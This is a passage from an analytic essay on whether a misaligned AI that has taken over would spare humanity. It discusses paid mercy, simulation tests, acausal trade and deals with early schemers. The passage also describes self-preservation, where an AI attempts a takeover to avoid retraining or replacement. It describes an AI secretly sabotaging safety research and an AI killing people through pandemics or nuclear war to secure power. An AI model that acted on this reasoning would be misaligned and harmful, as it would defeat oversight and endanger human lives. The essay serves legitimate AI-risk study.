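Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI's small concern for humans would stay separate from its other wishes. Humans who love nature would probably remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve people might want to improve them too. The supplement therefore distinguishes an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. The first might give people a good life once it had satisfied its larger aims, but the second could give them a life with something essential missing. As an extreme example, they describe an AI that has every human value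 except the love of novelty, and so makes people live the same best day over and over. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this would happen, because engineers skilled enough to get that close could probably fix the rest.

#### Wishes without safeguards

The supplement gives the example of an AI that grants every wish it can spare the resources for, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because so many people could make that wish. If each of 8 billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of making it on a given day, about eight people would make it on the first day on average, and the chance that nobody did would be about one in 3,000.

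The AI could keep people apart so that nobody's wish affected anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares think that all but the most cautious people would then ruin their own minds or lives. Soares also mentions that an AI that satisfied a baby's present preferences might never let it grow up. To prevent such disasters, the AI would have to refuse some wishes, and choosing which ones would take good judgment about what is good for people, which satisfying preferences was supposed to make unnecessary.

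#### Edited humans

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, rival companies and countries keep racing to develop AI, and the AIs take over. The AIs kill nearly everyone and later breed human-like creatures that spend all day in something like an office, reading reports on events and eagerly approving of them. These creatures are to humans roughly what corgis are to wolves, and they satisfy some of the drives that the AIs acquired in training. An AI that wanted human approval would find them more satisfying than real people, who sometimes disapprove.

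Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, similarly thinks that if an AI cared about anything human-like, it would probably prefer an exaggerated ideal of a human to the people who exist. He speculates that for a language model, that ideal might be a mind better suited than ours to producing internet text.

Another commenter compared the problem to loving one's country. A man may love the culture he grew up in, but if he could rewrite every detail, he would change so much that other people who loved it might be appalled. However, the commenter thought that even people with unlimited power wouldn't want to rebuild their friends to suit their own tastes, so it is possible to care about a particular being without wanting to change it. But the commenter didn't expect AIs to care about humans like that. Somebody else was less worried and bet that even highly optimised humans would still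 be people in the ways that matter. That seems plausible for mild changes, but hardly for the office creatures.

#### Frozen values

An AI that learned its morality in the 2020s could enforce it for tens of thousands of years. An AI trained on the writing of 1750 would have learned from a world where slavery was legal almost everywhere. If it had then held humanity to those standards, nobody could have abolished slavery. People today are presumably also wrong about some moral questions without knowing which ones.

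The AI could avoid freezing human morality by letting humanity change, but then it might influence how people change. The supplement describes an AI that keeps nudging people towards its own odd tastes until they become something they would once have found repulsive. Each nudge could be small enough for people to accept. These changes would be harder to notice than a frozen morality, since people would feel they were making their own progress.

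#### A paradise for nematodes

An AI that wants people to be happy also has to decide who counts as a person. In the supplement's example, the AI decides that all life forms count nearly equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

The danger depends on whether the AI cares about the animals that already exist or about the total amount of happiness. Suppose there are 50 billion nematodes for every person, and the AI divides a billionth of its resources equally among all people and nematodes. Using Ord's lowest estimate of the number of reachable stars, they would get a trillion stars, and humanity's share would be about 20. People could live very comfortably on that, provided the AI didn't ruin Earth for them while improving it for nematodes. But if the AI only wanted as many happy creatures as possible, it would have no reason to keep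 humans. A nematode may weigh less than a millionth of a gram, so the AI could make tens of billions of them from the matter in one human body.

Yudkowsky and Soares use such cases to argue that there are very many ways to care slightly about humanity, few of which lead to good outcomes. But the number of possibilities doesn't determine how likely each one is. Developers train an AI on a vast amount of human writing, in which "helping people" very rarely means filling the world with worms, so its values aren't a random pick from all the possibilities.

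### Could the AI simply ask?

Christiano thinks helping other creatures in a way they would want is simpler than Soares makes it sound. If the creatures strongly dislike the help, the helper should try something else. He says ordinary people understand this and would ask the creatures before doing anything drastic to them. Some utilitarians might impose help that the creatures regarded as no better than murder, but he considers that an unusual feature of utilitarians.

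Christiano imagines members of a weaker species discussing what will happen when humans arrive. One hopes that the humans, who gain nothing by killing them and seem to care a little about being nice, will leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will insist on transforming the species' society in a way as bad as death. Christiano thinks the first is more realistic. Respect for someone's preferences usually includes respect for their independence, so the humans wouldn't need a complete theory of what was good for the species to avoid destroying it.

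This is a strong reply when people would object at once. An AI that asked before it acted wouldn't turn anyone into an office pet, and it would learn quickly that humans don't want to be ruled by worms' interests. The reply is weaker against gradual change. Soares said he was mainly worried about creatures with inconsistent preferences who agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies who might commit themselves permanently if they could. He thought that helping such creatures safely would require working out what they would want if they were wiser and better informed, and he was much more sceptical that an AI would care about that.

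One commenter answered that a helper afraid of doing harm could leave the creatures alone and give them no new powers. Another suggested that the simplest form of pseudokindness would be to set aside some resources for a civilisation and never interfere with it. That would avoid most of the failures in the supplement. But a civilisation left alone could still destroy itself, perhaps by building another dangerous AI, and the superintelligence would have its own reasons to prevent that. Some interference therefore seems unavoidable, even if it is limited to the civilisation's border.

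Habryka's deeper objection was that the AI might stop caring about existing people after thinking for longer. He compared kindness towards existing weak agents to the concern that people in earlier ages had for the gods in the sky. Their descendants stopped caring because they came to understand the world differently and the old concern no longer referred to anything, not because they decided to be cruel to the gods. He expected ideas such as "agent" and "preference" to stop making sense in a similar way as an AI became more intelligent, and he thought that he himself might eventually give no special weight to beings who happened to be alive in 2022.

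Christiano didn't believe that humans would lose 99 percent of their kindness by reflecting on it, and Greenblatt also found the idea implausible. The comparison with gods isn't very convincing, because people gave up on the gods after concluding that they didn't exist. A superintelligence would have no such reason to give up on humans, who could tell it that they wanted to live. Habryka makes a stronger point when he says that nobody knows what an AI's values would be after it had reflected on them for a very long time, but that means its kindness could also grow.

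The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought haphazardly formed drives might commonly include concern for existing agents, and he found this plausible enough to give the outcome at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. He also considered that an AI might confine humanity within limits and then give people more power than they were wise enough to use. He didn't know where his view would settle. Earlier in the exchange, he had guessed that people would end up dead, though he doubted whether his confidence in that was above 90 percent.

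## Could others pay an AI to spare humanity?

An AI that cares nothing for humans might still spare them if someone paid it more than it lost by doing so. Suppose sparing them would delay its expansion by six months, and that it would lose a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies, as a result. The AI would then gain by sparing humans if someone gave it three galaxies in return. The payer might be aliens the AI meets in space, civilisations elsewhere that kept control of their own AIs, simulators who reward merciful AIs, or humans who promise an AI a share before any takeover.

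### Selling people to aliens

Soares thinks that if anyone pays for humanity, it will most likely be aliens on the border of the AI's territory. The AI could record people's brain states before killing them, store the records using almost no resources, and later offer them for sale. The aliens could pay on delivery, so neither side would have to rely on predictions about someone it had never met.

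The AI might have to wait a long time to meet aliens who could reward it for sparing humanity. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common they would probably have conquered Earth already. Even if the AI and the aliens both expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for at least 50 million years.

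The prospect of such a sale does little to protect living people. An AI that expects to sell human minds will keep them in whatever sellable form takes the fewest resources, and records take far fewer than an intact Earth. It would leave the planet alone only if buyers offered enough extra for untouched humans to make up for the delay.

### Simulated takeovers

Simulators could protect living people by making an AI unsure whether its world is real. Matolcsi traces this idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted to an online forum in 2007. *Things that could go wrong* (2007), a blog post about the idea, presents it as a possible last line of defence and lists ways it could fail. For instance, an AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its reasoning about probability might be too unusual for the idea to work. Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* as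 "anthropic capture", in which an AI behaves well because it suspects it is in a simulation whose owners will reward it. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly and argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests how it treats humans.

Matolcsi turns this into a detailed offer. Suppose humanity keeps control of its AIs and settles much of the universe. It then uses a small part of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build a superintelligence. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the humans running the simulation watch what it does.

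To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its own code so that it can't harm the humans on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it does all this, the owners reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on. Matolcsi rules out torturing it because he doesn't want to make threats.

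A real AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these tests, so it makes the change too. It may later conclude that its world is real, but by then it can no longer harm people.

Matolcsi would pay the full ten planets only if the AI left people alive and free, and would deduct something for each person killed in the takeover. He would pay two planets if only a small free population or a set of uploads survived. These payments are far too small for an AI that cares about the galaxies it would lose through a delay. He accepts this and says the owners should find out how much each AI expects to lose and promise it considerably more.

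An AI that only wanted to survive might do much more for people in exchange for a better chance of survival. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values. He would give it a 50 percent chance of survival if it merely left people safe and free, and at most 25 percent if it harmed them needlessly.

### How much would the payers have to offer?

Suppose that a fraction p of civilisations keep control of their AIs, and that each of these runs n simulated takeovers and pays R to every AI that shows mercy. In the remaining fraction, 1 − p, a real AI takes over and would lose c by sparing its makers. R and c are both shares of a reachable universe. For every civilisation there are then p·n simulated AIs and 1 − p real ones. An AI that can't tell which it is, and that wants as many resources as possible, shows mercy if

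p·n·R > (1 − p)·c

If p is 1 percent, n is 1 and c is 10⁻¹⁰, R must be slightly less than 10⁻⁸, or one part in a hundred million. The table keeps c at 10⁻¹⁰ and shows how R rises as control becomes rarer. The last column assumes that 8 billion people have divided their universe equally.

| Civilisations that keep control | Share each must pay in total | Galaxies | People who could pay it all |
|---|---|---|---|
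| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 200 | 80 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 2 million | 800,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 2 billion | 800 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | Everything | 20 billion | 8 billion |

The survivors have enough resources to make the offer unless control is extremely rare. The offer fails completely once p is about as small as c, because the survivors then don't own enough to cover the loss.

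Only the total payment, n·R, affects the result, so a thousand simulations that each pay a thousandth as much have the same effect as one. For this reason, Soares and Habryka both think the number of simulations is a distraction. The number would matter to an AI that cared only about what happened to itself, because its chance of being in a simulation would be p·n / (p·n + 1 − p). When p is 1 percent, this chance is 1 percent with one simulation per civilisation and 91 percent with a thousand. Matolcsi wants many simulations because the first AI to take over might reason this way. Soares replies that this plan depends on the AI being irrational in exactly the right way, which nobody knows how to arrange.

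### Trading without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can't communicate, each of whom acts on a prediction of what the other does. Suppose a civilisation that kept control wants humans elsewhere to live, and a distant AI that has taken over wants paperclips. They could trade as follows:

1. The civilisation works out which kinds of AI have probably taken over elsewhere and what they want.
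2. It predicts whether a paperclip-making AI would spare its makers in exchange for paperclips.
3. If it predicts that the AI would, it makes paperclips in its own territory. Otherwise it makes none.
4. The AI works out that such civilisations probably exist, and that they are predicting its choice.
5. It spares its makers, because that choice leads to more paperclips across all the places it cares about.

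For the trade to work, the AI must value paperclips it will never see, and the civilisation must make its payment depend on what the AI does. Soares stresses in his 2022 essay on decision theory that an AI capable of this reasoning doesn't cooperate out of friendliness. If the civilisation would make the paperclips whatever the AI did, the AI would kill its makers and still get the paperclips.

The prediction needn't be perfect. If it is right with probability q, mercy raises the AI's chance of payment from 1 − q to q, so the condition for a single payment becomes

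p·R·(2q − 1) > (1 − p)·c

With the earlier numbers, a civilisation that predicted correctly 60 percent of the time would have to pay five times as much as one that was always right. A civilisation that guessed at random could not buy anything. Soares doubts that people today could read an AI's mind well enough to do better than chance, so the payer would probably be a mature civilisation with its own superintelligence.

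In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld developed the idea of evidential cooperation in large worlds, which doesn't require anyone to predict a particular partner. The idea depends on the universe being large enough to contain many agents who reason alike but want different things. One agent's decision is evidence about what the others decide, even though it has no effect on them, much as one twin's choice from a menu is evidence about the other's. If the agent decides to help the others achieve their goals, it can expect more of them to be helping it.

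Suppose each agent can give up one unit of value to provide g units to someone else, and each receives help from one other agent on average. Let δ be how much an agent's decision to help raises its estimate of the chance that others help. Helping is then worthwhile when g·δ > 1. If g is 100, δ must exceed one percentage point.

An AI could spare its makers as its contribution, and civilisations that kept control of their AIs could make some of what it wants. But an AI that has just taken over faces very different choices from a civilisation that kept control, so one's decision may be little evidence of the other's. For this reason, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) rules out evidential cooperation between today's kind of AI and mature alien civilisations. Acausal trade seems more promising for humanity because it depends on accurate prediction and doesn't require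 the two sides to think alike.

### Could the AI tell that its world was real?

Soares expects a superintelligence to recognise when it is in the real world rather than a simulation, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run. An AI could test for this by making brilliant stock trades and seeing whether prices responded as they would if millions of people were reacting, or by solving problems whose answers are easy to check but take enormous computing power to find.

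These tests would expose a simulation built by people today, but Matolcsi relies on descendants who own galaxies and have superintelligences to help them. They could alter what the AI saw or even what it thought, or let life evolve on a real planet under a false sky. The AI also has to commit before it runs any tests. Waiting saves it c if its world is real and loses it R if it isn't, so a large enough payment also removes the incentive to wait.

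In another objection, which he later withdrew, Soares argued that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs had taken over elsewhere. They might pay in paperclips when the real AI wanted gold obelisks, or simulate AIs that existed nowhere. Matolcsi replied that they needn't match any particular AI. Suppose there are a thousand equally common kinds, and each surviving civilisation picks one at random to simulate and pay. Each kind then gets a thousandth of the payments, but it also controls only a thousandth of the lost worlds, so the bargain is as good as before. The AI would have as much trouble as the survivors in telling which worlds were real.

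Matolcsi proposed a bet on this, to be settled by judges, and Soares conceded the point while they were working out the terms. He noted that the survivors could also avoid guessing by watching planets in their own territory until some native species was about to build a misaligned AI. But then they wouldn't need to hide, because they could offer to buy the species from its AI. Soares therefore still thinks the scheme amounts to a sale to local aliens. Matolcsi also wants to run some artificial simulations, to protect people whose AI eventually discovers that it has no friendly neighbours.

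### How many civilisations keep control?

Those willing to trade with an AI for humanity's survival may be too rare to offer it enough. Part of the argument is about other versions of humanity. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, tiny chance events split history into branches, and people might keep control of AI in some branches and lose it in others.

Soares warns that someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of success shouldn't assume that it succeeds in 20 percent of branches. The problem may be too hard for a civilisation at our level of competence, in which case nearly all branches fail. If success would take a coincidence as unlikely as 75 coin tosses all landing heads, the fraction of branches that succeed, p, is about one in 4 × 10²². Survivors who gave up their entire universe could then buy roughly one star for each branch that failed.

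Matolcsi answered that the survivors needn't have split off recently. They could come from a history that diverged from ours 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to ours to think of the same plan. He and Greenblatt also argued that Soares's figure was inconsistent with his choice of career. Greenblatt supposed that Soares's existence lowers the chance of a takeover by one in ten billion. Whether his parents had him or a different child depended on tiny chance events, so just a few such events can change humanity's odds by vastly more than one part in 4 × 10²².

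Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses' worth of luck would very likely be enough if history could diverge 50 years ago, since different people would then be born. But he thought survivors from such distant branches would have many more doomed populations to rescue, and might prefer those most like themselves. Greenblatt's argument makes the figure of one in 4 × 10²² hard to defend if history has several decades to diverge, but it doesn't show that p is large enough. He acknowledged that trade would be difficult if only one branch in ten billion survived. According to the table, survivors would then have to give up everything they had to buy a six-month delay.

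If humanity lost control of its AI, aliens that had kept control of theirs could pay it to spare humanity. Greenblatt guesses that species produced by evolution control about half of all resources, that they care a lot about not being exterminated, and that many would pay moderate amounts to save others. He thinks the trade would still be affordable if they controlled only a thousandth of resources. Civilisations would in effect insure one another, since those that kept control would pay to save those that didn't. Soares replies that this insurance would be expensive if most civilisations failed for the same reason. Nobody has evidence about how often aliens keep control of their AIs, so either man could be right.

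### Would the survivors pay?

Even if enough civilisations keep control, they might prefer to spend their resources on something else. The trade moves planets from worlds where humanity succeeded to worlds where it failed, and because the AI must gain from the trade, the survivors give up more than the others receive. Soares guesses that one large universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Habryka says he doesn't plan to spend his share this way, and that if he wanted more people to experience living on Earth, he would simulate Earth directly.

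Matolcsi agrees that paying an AI to spare humanity is a bad deal for someone who only wants as much total value as possible. He would pay because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He adds that only a few people have to agree with him. If a year's delay took one hundred-millionth of the universe, and everyone alive had an equal share of the universe, 80 people could pay for it.

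He wanted to commit himself now because he feared losing interest once he was safe. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised him to promise only to think carefully about the plan later, since acausal trade could be dangerous and nobody understands it well. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for work on decision theory, doubted that such a commitment was possible. He compared it to a child yelling at his future self to spend all his money on comic books and action figures. The adult would ignore the child, so an AI couldn't count on the payment.

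Matolcsi replied that the adult probably would keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. Wei Dai answered that this amount seems trivial to people today because extra money soon stops being useful to them, but that people who wanted to fill the universe with as much value as possible would mind losing even one galaxy.

The trade doesn't require certainty that the survivors will keep their side of it, though Wei Dai is right that nobody can bind a civilisation millions of years from now. Another commenter suggested that an unsure AI might put the chance at one half, in which case the survivors would only have to offer twice as much. At a 10 percent chance they would have to offer ten times as much, or about one part in ten million when p is 1 percent. Matolcsi thinks people would easily agree to give that much. Greenblatt thought that commitments made today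 were unnecessary except under fairly narrow assumptions, because the AI would predict what the survivors eventually chose to do.

### Rival bidders

Other agents may also bid for the AI's resources. Soares imagines an AI in another lost world that will turn two planets into paperclips if this one turns a single planet into staples. That offer makes every planet the AI controls worth twice as much to it, so anyone who wants humanity spared has to offer twice as much. The AI could still spare humanity, since with 20 billion galaxies it can accept both offers. Competing bids would have to raise the value of its resources enormously before those who want humanity spared could no longer offer enough.

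Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, suggested that the AI might counter such offers itself. After wiping out humanity, it could run simulations of young AIs in which nobody pays for mercy. Because it wins far more often than humans do, it could run many more simulations than they could, and a young AI would then conclude that it was probably in one of those. But simulations that pay nothing for either choice don't change the payment condition. The AI could reward its simulated copies for killing people, but if it only wants paperclips, it would just be paying itself. Matolcsi accepts that the tactic might work for an AI that mainly wants to survive, since it could promise all its copies eternal life.

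Buyers who want humans for their own purposes are a more serious problem. Soares expects kind buyers to be a minority, and thinks people whose minds are sold should expect something weird. A buyer might collect extinct species or reshape them to its own taste. The AI can copy records any number of times, so even after a kind civilisation paid generously for a person, the AI could sell the same person to a cruel one.

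Matolcsi's offer is safer in this respect because it pays an AI to leave living people alone. It still depends on the AI believing that its simulators probably want this. Matolcsi thinks the most natural guess is that the simulators are a successful human-like civilisation, since it would have a strong interest in how its own history might have gone wrong. In his 2022 essay, Soares saw no reason why simulators would reward kindness to humans instead of, say, skill at making paperclips. He later conceded that a large enough share of aliens to matter might feel obliged to help civilisations that would have done the same for them.

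### Promises made before a takeover

While humans are still in charge, they could also promise an AI a share of future resources. This might give a weaker AI a reason to help prevent a takeover, but it wouldn't persuade an AI that had already taken over to spare humanity, because that AI would have everything anyway.

Redwood Research illustrates this with two fictional models from 2028. The first is secretly misaligned and sabotages safety research, but is too weak to seize power. Its more capable successor arrives in December and eventually takes over. The company might have prevented the takeover by paying the first model to reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report any security flaws it knew of.

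Redwood Research considers deals in which humans would keep control and give a share of future resources to AIs that have no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Suppose an AI values resources linearly and has a 1 percent chance of taking all of them. If people offer it 2 percent, it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they will keep their word, and they have a 70 percent chance of staying in control with its help, the offer is worth about 1.1 percent to it, slightly more than attempting a takeover. An AI with satiable values might accept far less. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* says buying off such AIs would be "super cheap" as a fraction of all future resources.

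The AI would also need a way to collect payment. It can't enforce a contract in court, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The AI company would donate money on the AI's behalf, and most of it would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

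The AI might not believe any of this. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control so much of what an AI experiences that it cannot easily judge their promises. Training AIs on false information makes the problem worse. AIs face a similar difficulty, since one that admits to being misaligned may be unable to prove it to sceptics.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that nobody has to rely on long-term promises. Such deals could reward an AI with computing time or a donation to a cause it favours. But an AI that wanted galaxies would have to trust people to hand them over long after they had stopped needing its help. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about whether to bargain with AIs at all.

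## How could people die even if sparing them is cheap?

Sparing humanity takes a billionth of an AI's resources or less only if the AI has already won. An AI that could still lose has to consider whether sparing people lowers its chance of winning, and even a small reduction would matter far more to it than a short delay. It might therefore kill billions of people whom it would have spared if it had been confident of winning.

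### The price before an AI is secure

Suppose an AI has a chance p of winning all the reachable resources if it kills most people, and a slightly lower chance, p − ε, if it spares them. Sparing them also delays its expansion, which loses it a share d of the resources. If it values resources linearly, mercy reduces what it can expect to gain by

p − (p − ε)(1 − d) = ε + (p − ε)d

A month's delay makes d about one in 60 billion. If sparing people lowers the AI's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, ε is one in a thousand, which is 60 million times as large. An AI that would give up a billionth of everything for humanity will spare people only if this lowers its chance of winning by less than one in a billion. It could hardly be sure the risk was that small while people still controlled armies and data centres.

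In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt therefore expects that very slight concern for humans would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. He thinks much stronger concern could prevent many of them, for instance if human survival were one of the AI's main aims.

Once humans can no longer threaten the AI, ε falls almost to zero, and the AI again gives up very little by sparing them. In his reply to Soares, Christiano says that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing from it because it could guard against humans so easily. On this view, the most dangerous time is between an AI's first bid for power and when it becomes secure.

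### Killing people to win or keep power

An AI only a little more capable than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that once such an AI had enough robots to run its own industry, it could greatly simplify the rest of its plan by starting a deadly pandemic. Another commenter was more worried about nuclear war, since the weapons already exist and would harm people more than machines. Greenblatt thought a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, with fewer than a billion dying directly. The commenter accepted that his own information was out of date.

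Neither attack would easily kill everyone. Researchers writing in Scientific American concluded that the main obstacle to extinction by pandemic is communities that would isolate themselves. To kill these survivors, the AI would have to hunt them down or let its industry make the planet uninhabitable. But by then it might be secure enough that a slight concern for humans could start to affect what it did. So it might kill most people during its takeover and protect the rest afterwards.

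Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed, and he thinks the same would be true of AIs. Several commenters objected that coup leaders want people to rule over and foreign countries to trade with, whereas an AI might need neither. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off their country's minerals also need very few of its citizens. The objection is still a good one for an AI that can run mines and power plants with robots. Until an AI can do that, it would depend on human workers and allies, and killing many people would make them harder to keep.

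An AI could also avoid a fight by gaining control gradually. Greenblatt points to *AI 2027*, in which the AIs kill people only at the end, when doing so makes almost no difference to their chances of success. Killing people earlier would have provoked a stronger response and made the result less predictable. He also asks how much an AI would gain by killing 90 percent of people instead of 30 percent. If killing 30 percent had already broken up governments and armies, killing more might add little to its chances.

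One commenter thought a takeover without mass death was plausible only if a single AI became overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly, a scenario Greenblatt finds unlikely. The gradual route in *AI 2027* is a good answer, provided people keep handing over control without noticing what is happening.

An AI that had taken over might still kill people to stop them from building another superintelligence, as Soares expects. But people would need large data centres and advanced chips to build one, so the AI could remove most of the danger by seizing those, without killing anyone. It would have a stronger reason to kill if it couldn't be sure of finding every data centre, or if someone was about to finish a rival.

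### Failed takeovers

People could also die in failed takeovers. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity might be too weak to succeed. It could still kill a great many people, and Christiano mentions that weak AIs might carry out threats to make humans back down.

An AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it may prefer a takeover attempt with a 1 percent chance of winning everything to the near certainty of getting nothing. About 99 out of 100 such attempts would fail, but they could still kill people. Redwood Research therefore points out in its notes that a safety measure could reduce these deaths even if it didn't prevent an eventual takeover.

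More AIs also mean more chances that one of them will benefit from mass death. If ten rogue AIs each had an independent 5 percent chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A commenter replied that the number of AIs mattered less than the strength of the strongest, because almost any AI that still had to fear humans would benefit from killing them. Greenblatt didn't accept this, because an attack could also provoke people to fight back while they still could.

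### Two AIs in a race

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AIs, in which an AI can lose much of its share of resources by delaying even briefly.

Suppose two AIs have equal amounts of industry and each doubles its industry every ten days. One of them stops growing for a month to protect humans while the other carries on. The second AI doubles three times and becomes eight times as large. The first now has one unit of industry out of nine, so its share has fallen from a half to a ninth. If both then grow at the old rate until they have divided up the reachable universe, the ratio stays the same. In general, an AI that pauses for t days ends up with a share of

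1 / (1 + 2^(t/10))

| Length of the pause | How much the rival grows | Share left to the AI that paused |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.3% | 49.9% |
| One day | 7% | 48.3% |
| Ten days | 2 times | 33.3% |
| 30 days | 8 times | 11.1% |
| 60 days | 64 times | 1.5% |

The total is almost unchanged, because the rival takes nearly everything that the first AI gives up. But the first AI loses 39 percent of the reachable universe by pausing for a month. A single AI with no rival would lose one part in 60 billion, which is about 23 billion times less. The 39 percent figure also assumes that the rival doesn't use its advantage to destroy the first AI.

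An AI might not have to stop growing completely. If it used 1 percent of its industry for a month to build shelters, and so grew 1 percent more slowly, its share would fall only from 50 to about 49.5 percent. That is a much smaller loss than a full pause would cause, but it is still about 300 million times what a secure AI would lose from a month's delay. An AI that gave humans only a billionth of its concern wouldn't accept it.

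With an enforceable agreement, the AIs would lose little more by sparing humanity than a single secure AI would. If both paused for a month, each would keep its half, and together they would lose one part in 60 billion. This could work even if only one of them cared about humans. The other would lose about one part in 120 billion by pausing, so the first could give it slightly more than that in exchange. An AI willing to give up a billionth of everything would have to give up far less than that.

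The AIs would have to catch cheating quickly. One that secretly kept growing for three days would become 23 percent larger than the other, so each would need to inspect the other's factories almost constantly. A commenter on Soares's essay saw no clear reason why AIs would coordinate more easily than people do. Another thought the AIs could agree to divide the universe but forget to include humanity in the negotiations. An agreement would only let the AIs spare humanity using few resources, and at least one of them would still have to ask for humanity to be spared.

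A third commenter compared rival AIs to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly while they conquered other peoples. He expected the AIs to reach an agreement eventually, but thought they would look to humanity much like a single conqueror. If they reached it only after ruining Earth, it would be too late to save most people.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree here because he thinks it would be easier for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, humanity is less likely to die in a war between AIs, but its survival would then depend on whether that AI cares about people.

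### Impatience and neglect

An impatient AI may refuse to wait for humans even when it has no rival. Suppose the value it places on an outcome falls at a small rate r for each year it waits. A one-month delay then reduces the value of its whole future by about r/12. Redwood Research's notes treat an AI as impatient when a month's delay reduces that value by much more than one part in a million. Even slight impatience can meet this threshold, because one part in a million corresponds to a rate of only 0.0012 percent a year, at which the AI values an outcome half as much if it comes 58,000 years later.

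Such an AI would care very little about most of the reachable universe. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and at this rate the AI would value it less than a trillionth as much as if it were nearby. In the argument from spare resources, a month seems trivial because there are so many distant galaxies. An impatient AI would place almost no value on those galaxies, so the month would matter much more to it.

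Greenblatt's point that impatient AIs have less to gain from a takeover holds for very impatient ones. If an AI valued things half as much for each year it had to wait, a takeover that took ten years would be worth about a thousandth as much to it as an immediate one. But if the reduction were 0.0012 percent a year, the same wait would lower the value by only about 0.012 percent. Mild impatience can therefore greatly increase how much an AI loses by sparing people, without making a takeover noticeably less attractive.

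An AI might also care enough to save humans but never act on it, much as human organisations neglect tiny aims because arranging anything takes time and attention. If a company that earns $100 billion a year devoted a billionth of its income to some aim, it would have $100 to spend, and a single meeting about how to spend it would cost more. A superintelligence could avoid much of this problem by giving the task to a copy of itself, and billions of people would be reminding it that they wanted to live.

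An AI that wanted to spare humanity would have to act during the first months of its expansion, when it would be busiest. It could postpone most small aims, but if it put this one off until the oceans had boiled, it would be too late to save people. Even so, Greenblatt's view that such neglect is unlikely seems reasonable if the AI is capable and its motive is settled.

### Greenblatt's estimate

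All of Greenblatt's figures assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20 percent chance that this motive fails, for reasons such as a race, impatience or neglect. That leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that the motive protects people from industrial expansion.

He then makes two small adjustments. He thinks there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that AIs would give human survival more than a thousandth of the weight in their decisions, which would probably overcome most of the obstacles. This lowers the chance of failure from 20 to about 15 percent. AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more. He ends up with about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, and adds the other two causes of death:

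| Cause | Risk of mass death | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply to cases in which industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects an average of 35 percent of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points. The expected share of people who die is therefore roughly 50 percent.

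In a later, more pessimistic comment, Greenblatt raised his estimates to perhaps a 35 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something similarly bad to them, and about a 25 percent chance of something effectively like extinction. Besides the 35 percent chance mentioned earlier that AIs would care enough for their own reasons, he gave a 75 percent chance that trade would give them an incentive to spare people, provided they cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

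If these two motives were independent, the chance of an AI having at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 percent, close to Greenblatt's original 85. But he agrees that they are connected, since evidence that kindness is rare would count against both, and this would lower the combined chance. Someone who rejects the arguments for trade would be left with only the 35 percent chance of kindness. Allowing for a 20 percent chance of failure, a small motive would then protect people in 28 percent of takeovers. Greenblatt's relatively hopeful total therefore depends heavily on outsiders compensating the AI for sparing humanity.

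### Christiano, Levin and Soares

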